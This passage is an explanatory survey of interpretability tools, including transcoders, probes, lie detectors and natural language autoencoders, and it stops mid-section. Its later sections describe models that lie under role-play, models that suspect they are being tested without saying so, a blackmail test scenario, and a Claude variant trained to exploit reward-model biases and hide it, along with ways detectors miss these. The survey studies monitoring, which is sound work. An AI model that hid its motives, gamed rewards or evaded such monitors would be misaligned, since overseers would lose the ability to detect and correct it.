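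The network's second-layer neuron computes the answer from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and the network can't produce the answer without it. But anyone reading this CLT would conclude that the network looks up the answer from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ in one step. Ordinary transcoders also reconstructed the layers perfectly, but the one for the second layer took only $e$ to $h$ as input, as the real neuron does.

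Ameisen and colleagues hoped that making a CLT reconstruct every layer, not just the final output, would reduce this risk, but added that "we cannot guarantee that the replacement model has learned the same mechanisms". In this example, the CLT matched the network after each of its two layers. A CLT feature can calculate a later state without using the one before it, so comparing states after every step fails here, although it seemed a good way to tell sorting algorithms apart.

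### Why skipping a step is cheap

A lookup table normally needs many more units than a computation in steps. For ten XORs joined by AND, the stepwise network would need 21 neurons and the lookup table 1,024 entries. One might therefore expect the sparsity penalty to favour the true account, but the penalty charges for features that are active, not for those that exist. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues use

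$$\lambda \tanh\left(c\, \|d_i\|\, z_i\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ is a single long list made by joining all its output directions. The function tanh rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off near 1.

Suppose a feature writes to $N$ layers, with a direction of length 1 for each. The joined list has length $\sqrt{N}$, just as the merged feature for birds and penguins had length $\sqrt{2}$. While tanh is roughly proportional to its input, one feature that writes to 16 layers adds a penalty of 4 units, and 16 separate features add 16. Once tanh levels off, the penalties are about 1 and 16. If developers cap the number of active features instead, the extra output directions don't count toward the cap.

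In the XOR network, three neurons are active when both XORs are true, one for each XOR and one for the answer. In the proportional range, three separate features would incur a penalty of 3, while a single lookup feature that writes all three values would incur a penalty of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The error is zero either way, so the objective is lower for the account that skips a step.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each output direction separately, which would remove this reduction in the penalty. They have not tested it, and a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let features write only to the next few layers, which would also make training take less compute, but steps within that range could still disappear.

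### GPT-2, Gemma and the MIT licence

It is harder to establish whether CLTs skip steps in real language models. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 in closely matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. They then traced several dozen prompts through publicly available transcoders of both kinds for Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers with the CLT, whereas every layer contributed about equally with ordinary transcoders.

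Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that correctly merged repeated features, as intended, would also shift activity towards early layers. We therefore can't tell from this pattern alone whether a CLT has removed repetition or skipped a real step.

In one case study, the explanation of a model's prediction depended heavily on the tool used. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B has memorised the text and predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the graph from ordinary transcoders, two groups of late features produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. This suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction. In the CLT's graph, a "sell" feature draws mainly on features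 in the first two layers that respond to particular words or are active almost everywhere, which instead suggests that the model has simply memorised the text.

The verb features also activate outside the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 other prompts. Pushing them in the negative direction made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

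This favours the first account, since the features have an effect in the original model. But intervening on a direction can change the output even if that direction normally does little, and the model may have memorised this sentence so thoroughly that it barely needs the grammar. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which account is correct without ground truth. They say the CLT may be right, and the ordinary transcoders may have introduced an intermediate step that the original model doesn't use.

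### Whether it matters if the predictions are right

In an online discussion of the work, one reader thought faithfulness was really about getting new inputs right, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness required more. As with the two sorting programs, two models could multiply any numbers perfectly by different methods, and their outputs would match on every input. The reader did not want to argue about definitions, and cared about unfaithfulness only when it led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

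The XOR network can be used to work out what is at stake. An idealised version of the lookup has four units, one for each choice of signs in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\big)$$

and adds them up. (The CLT's trained features were messier.) This sum equals $i$ not just on the 16 original inputs but for all values between −1 and 1. The accounts come apart outside that range, or when someone intervenes:

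| Case | Real network | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = 1, d = −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a = 0, b = 0, c = 1.5, d = −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| As in the first case, but with e forced to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Believing the lookup does no harm to someone who only uses inputs between −1 and 1 and never looks inside the network. But people mostly trace circuits to change a model or predict its behavior in unusual conditions, and the lookup gives wrong answers in those cases. So the reader's practical standard and Lange's stricter one often agree, if interventions count as new inputs. They still disagree about cases like multiplication when nobody looks at the intermediate steps.

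### Paraphrases and proven bounds

Even without new kinds of input, a small change of wording can alter the explanation. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, listed the 20 most active features for a sentence, paraphrased the sentence, and listed them again. They scored the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share 11 features, for example, score 0.38. These are averages over layers for some of the SAEs and transcoders they tested:

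| Stand-in | One synonym | All content words changed | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The falls of 73% and 95% that the paper emphasises come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE. Most of the others had smaller falls, but swapping in one synonym often changed several of the 20 features.

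In its more alarming opening example, Gemma receives a request to describe how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of the eight most active SAE features concern biology. After an attack, all four drop out of the top eight, so an auditor who relied on them might let the request through. But the attack searched the region of activation space spanned by paraphrases such as "somebody" for "someone", and the point it found may not be the activation of any actual sentence.

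Tests like these show only that the overlap can fall at least this far. To get guarantees, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a statement about every point in a region instead of sampling some of them. They draw a box around the activations of the paraphrases at one layer, and look for the smallest $\delta$ such that, for every activation $h$ in the box and every number $j$ in the output,

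$$\left|\mathrm{MLP}(h)_j - \mathrm{TC}(h)_j\right| \le \delta$$

where TC is the transcoder. For an SAE, they compare the activation with its reconstruction. Their verifier passes the whole box through both networks at once and proves an upper limit on the gap, while a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap was not just an artefact of loose proofs.

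They then retrained a GPT-2 SAE with a loss that penalises the range of possible errors over the whole box. This lowered the proven upper limit by about 90%, and the SAE also had 81% fewer active features. This is an improvement on the third premise because the limit holds for every activation in the box, including combinations of numbers that no sentence produces but interventions often do. However, the box is still too small for the researchers to link the guarantees from one layer to the next and cover the whole model. For this SAE, it would have to be about five times larger.

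Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful if $\delta$ is small enough, but this guarantee covers only outputs. A verifier that compared the XOR network's answers with the idealised lookup's over all inputs from −1 to 1 would certify a gap of exactly zero, even though the lookup skips one of the network's steps.

The explanation remained unstable even with a much smaller gap. After retraining, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 across the box. The SAE may not be the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. If the model's computation changes, a faithful explanation should change too. An SAE that always showed the same 20 features would be perfectly stable but would give an auditor no information.

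## Reading a property from activations: probes

People often don't need to follow a model's whole computation. To monitor a model for lies, for example, it might be enough to read one property from its activations, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations without changing the model.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe a typical example. They give a model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", label each one true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$), and record the activation $h$ at the last token. If $\mu$ is the average activation, the probe's estimate of the probability that a statement is true is

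$$p = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ to lower the standard loss for classifiers,

$$-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

which is small when $p$ is close to the label.

High accuracy on new statements of the same kind shows that the property can be decoded, meaning that the activations contain enough information to work out the label. People often conclude more than this. Suppose a probe can tell from a word's activation whether the word is a noun. The model may still have no representation of nouns, because the activation might only identify the word, leaving the probe to learn which words are nouns. Or the model may represent nouns but not use that representation when it predicts text. Or the probe may respond to something that usually accompanies nouns, such as a preceding "the". Accuracy supports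 only the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property, which is that the activation carries information about it.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore measured how well a probe learns labels that the model cannot have learned. Their main task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are results for ELMo, an early language model:

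| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe does nearly as well on random tags. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

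*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the activations hold no information about the random tags. If an activation clearly identifies its word, even a weak probe can look up that word's random tag. The paper's own method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74% on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite.

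Researchers still use control tasks, but now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

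### Removing the property

Control tasks cannot show whether the model uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed its direction from the activations. For a single direction $w$ of length one, this means replacing $h$ with

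$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on the remaining activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
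|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can easily find where phrases begin and end, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property, though six is a small sample.

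Removing one property may also remove others that are correlated with it. To check this, the researchers gave BERT the deleted property back as an explicit input and retrained its last step. This restored word prediction for most properties, but not for grammatical relations between words. To erase these relations, the method had to remove 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage.

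A finding that the model does not use a property may hold only for the layer and inputs tested. These activations came from the end of the network, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The words were also visible, whereas BERT is trained to predict hidden ones. When the researchers hid the words, removing phrase boundaries from the activations lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for removing random directions.

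### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, and nobody has labels for what a model believes. People can label what they know, but a model might repeat a popular misconception or know something its developers don't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing labels with the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is the clearest case of the argument from the training objective.

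CCS takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$). It records the activation for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe $p$ then gives each version a probability of being true. The loss for one question is

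$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe with a low loss would find the knowledge stored in the model, because truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". They called the work a proof of concept and did not claim a guarantee. Across ten datasets, their method, CCS, answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for answers taken from the models' outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions before the prompt to make UnifiedQA's outputs less accurate. The model's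 accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy stayed at about 83%, so the probe was not just copying the model's output.

### A perfect score for an irrelevant mark

The hope depends on few other features being consistent and confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of sorting questions into two groups has a matching probe with the best possible loss. Suppose each question ends with a stray word, either "banana" or "shed", and a probe answers "Yes" to banana questions and "No" to shed questions:

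| Question | Correct answer | Stray word | Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is ice cold? | Yes | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is ice hot? | No | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is perfectly consistent, because it always reverses its output for the opposite answer, and it gives every output with full confidence. Its loss is therefore zero, even though half its outputs are wrong. The objective permits a truth probe but does not encourage one over a banana probe.

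Imperfect probes have the same problem. If the two probabilities for a question are 0.9 and 0.2, swapping them reverses the answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally, for a slightly corrected loss, that any probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any other way.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can implement them or that training will find them. Both versions of a question contain the same stray word, so detecting the word isn't enough to tell them apart. A linear probe also needs a direction in the activations that combines the word with the answer, separating "banana, Yes" and "shed, No" from the other two combinations. Only experiments can show whether real models have such directions.

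Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS was meant to classify each review as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly distinguished the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of an expert called Alice ("Alice thinks it is positive"), CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes then predicted Alice's answer about a new company, but were still accurate on other topics.

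These probes may not have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, a probe could get the same result in the film-review test by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Either way, it isn't detecting truth. The activations still contained information about the truth, since probes trained with labels did well in all their experiments. Much of the original success of CCS may also come from its pairs of prompts rather than its loss. Principal component analysis of the same pairs gives similar answers, even though it ignores consistency and looks for the direction of greatest variation.

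*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method by changing the normalisation step to reduce the influence of prominent distractors. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and other methods that don't use task labels in less artificial conditions, and found none reliable. For example, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

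They also tried unbalanced training sets, which are common in practice. Most computer code, for instance, is harmless. The normalisation step may explain why this is a problem for CCS. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

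### Truth probes on new data

Labels rule out the banana probe, but not a probe for something that correlates with truth throughout the training data. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities and found that they were nearly perfect from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because "not" makes statements with matching pairs false and those with mismatched pairs true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but a researcher who tested only un-negated statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

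Probes meant to detect lies have similar problems. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, true answers came from the ordinary assistant and false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed just by noticing the character's instructions. In the second, both answers followed the same character's instructions. A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, and the probe compared "(13)" with "[11]". These are AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B for four types of training data and for a new probe that the researchers trained themselves:

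| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

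Three of the four earlier probe types look reliable until they are tested on cases where truth and obedience differ, just as "5a" looked right while $a$ always equalled $b$. The new probe's training data include cases where obeying means giving a false answer, which is like adding $a = 1$, $b = 0$. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its improvement on the characters is real evidence because it never trained on them. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

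Probes generalize better when they are trained on broader data. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked well on the other four. But these probes were close to chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user or when the prompt told it to act as a dishonest person. A probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on all of them. A single direction can therefore work for every known kind even if training on one kind doesn't find it, though Ying and colleagues warn that it might still miss new kinds of deception.

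The same direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on basic facts, then told the model that it was "opposite day". After a few exchanges, the probe ranked false answers above true ones. They retrained it with opposite-day examples to make it robust, then replayed a conversation in which a model discussed its own consciousness. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its rankings reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?"

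It is hard to say whether the probe failed here, because if the model has taken on a role, the probe may be correctly detecting what counts as true in that role. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say. That is sensible for safety, since users receive the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. But a probe could then fail their test because it correctly detects what is true within the role.

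### Using a probe's direction to change the model

If a model uses the direction that a probe finds, moving activations along it should change the model's behaviour. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with factual questions, measuring the difference in log probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the direction that worked for all kinds reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but the direction that best detected falsehoods in general was not the best for making the model more truthful.

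Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to list the features most aligned with a truth probe's direction. They separately listed the features that most affected whether Gemma 2 9B answered "True" or "False" when told to deceive. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing features only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

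The gap was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then reversed 12% of answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe reversed 8.5%. The comparison also favored the shared features, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. Removing them didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of 90 reversals went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

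A probe can also overstate the size of an effect. Guo and colleagues fitted probes that predicted a model's output from single SAE features, then changed those features slightly. For the features with the largest predicted effects, the typical prediction was more than a hundred times the actual change in output.

### Labels for deception

For deception, even the labels are in doubt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to validate a detector of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some end. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding to the name. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its false statement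 is sincere. A probe that predicts the labels accurately on such examples may therefore not be detecting deception.

Using models that researchers have trained to lie doesn't fully solve this. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that these models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. The results also depend heavily on the choice of examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors in an earlier benchmark often failed on a different kind of lie, especially if the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

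Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether an example is strategic by changing what the model believes about its audience. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent might think, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. A model that gives the same false answer whatever its audience knows is probably responding to a cue. Each check takes careful work, and a probe needs many labelled examples.

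## Describing activations in words

A probe tests for one property, which researchers have to choose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short passages of English, which can include things researchers didn't think to test for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one such conversation, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. This led them to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

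### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, is a full copy. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a trained linear step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average of

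$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Two plain copies can't learn this from scratch, because a verbaliser that has never been given an activation in place of a word produces nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. One text, about Korean history, broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to come next. The verbaliser learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance.

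Reinforcement learning then raises this figure to the 60 to 80% mentioned earlier. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description's reward is the negative of its reconstruction error, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A KL penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving its next-token probabilities away from those it had after the warm start, which Šekrst and Geld explain keeps the descriptions in fluent English.

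The text affects the loss only through $\mathrm{AR}(z)$. Two texts that produce the same reconstruction get the same score, even if one is true and the other is false or gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that their objective does not require the text to be readable or relevant. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained went up.

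Anthropic's announcement gives a different impression, with a title about turning "Claude's thoughts into text" and an introduction that calls NLAs a method that "does speak for itself—literally". Anthropic warns further down that explanations can be wrong, and says it tries to confirm findings by other means before fully trusting them. Šekrst and Geld found that press coverage repeated the talk of thoughts but omitted the technical paper's caution. They worry that a regulator who has read such coverage will treat an explanation as testimony, and the lack of one as proof of innocence.

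### Tests with known answers

Training might still produce true explanations, although the objective doesn't reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests in which they could predict something an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. For all three Claude models they studied, the explanations did better on these tests as training went on. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one test. The researchers point out that a language model reading the original text would probably do well on every test, so the results show that explanations become more informative, but not that they contain information beyond what is in the text.

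Meanwhile, false claims about the text did not become less common, and the writing got worse. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, an explanation of the Korean passage correctly identified the subject but cited a historical source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes.

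Šekrst and Geld conclude from the claim-deletion test described earlier that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject. Removing a false claim on a related subject damaged the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. The test also seems to show some pressure towards truth, but they attribute this to true claims usually being the closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model believes or intends.

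In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but can't report. They had Qwen3-8B guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen guessed better from NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. This is good evidence that the descriptions convey information the model would not otherwise state, though Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, guessed even better from the text alone.

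Results were less encouraging for questions about why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing collected wrong answers that Qwen gave to multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. When they removed the hint, Qwen answered half of the questions correctly and repeated its mistake on the rest. NLA descriptions became more useful for distinguishing these cases early in training, but neither further training nor a better NLA design helped after that. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

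NLAs work surprisingly well on some kinds of input they never trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". When the activations came from the words themselves, 80 to 87% of the descriptions of the result named the right word (here, "queen"), and almost none named the subtracted word. Even in cases where the activation for the added word ("woman") alone would never have produced the right word, 77 to 82% of descriptions of the combination named it. The researchers also subtracted a model's activations from those of a version trained to keep a secret word, and the NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most such models. These results support the third premise for a new kind of input, at least for identifying which concept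 an activation represents.

### Editing the description to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's explanation mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to be about a mouse, with "house" in place of "habit" and "cheese" in place of "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation:

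$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly chose "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at roughly half, because some completions fell apart, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

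Perhaps the edit simply made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting difference to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random direction. (The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

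Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers earn a penalty. It would respond the same way whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. The method also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser, because a reconstructor that has learned what "penalty" means can supply a useful direction even if the verbaliser made up the original explanation.

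### Suspicions of being tested

Anthropic uses NLAs to check whether Claude suspects during a safety test that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's results changed when the belief should change. They took explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 evaluations Claude never voiced any suspicion. The share of flagged transcripts was lower in real use. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards thoughts of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic never raised the share and often lowered it, although some of the drops were within the noise.

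These results show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that only registered artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would differ in the same way. One excerpt counted as evidence of awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", supports their point because it could describe recognition of a format without any thought about being watched.

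According to the announcement, NLAs indicate that Claude knows it is being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test. The technical paper warns against reading such figures in absolute terms, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If only one explanation in 200 mentioned a test by accident, and the 50 explanations were independent, the share of flagged transcripts would be

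$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

The much lower rates in real use make it unlikely that accidents explain the 26%, but the figure is still a poor measure of how often Claude holds the belief. The method can also miss clear cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. Even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it.

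### Looking for a hidden motive

The auditing experiment comes closer to having ground truth because researchers built the motive into the model. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that grade answers during training). They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour without seeing any training data. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

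This shows that NLAs can be useful for auditing, but it is less clear where the useful text came from. The NLA was trained only on generic text, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model and so began with knowledge of the invented study. Some explanations named the study. They might have described what was in the activation, or the activation might have prompted the verbaliser to recall something from its own training. An auditor can use either kind of explanation, but only the first is faithful to the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, even though they presumably began with the same knowledge, which favours the first reading.

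### A false start that scores almost as well

If true descriptions led to much better reconstructions than false ones, reinforcement learning should correct a verbaliser that starts out writing falsehoods. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the descriptions used in the warm start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the results, for which a language model judged whether each claim was plausible:

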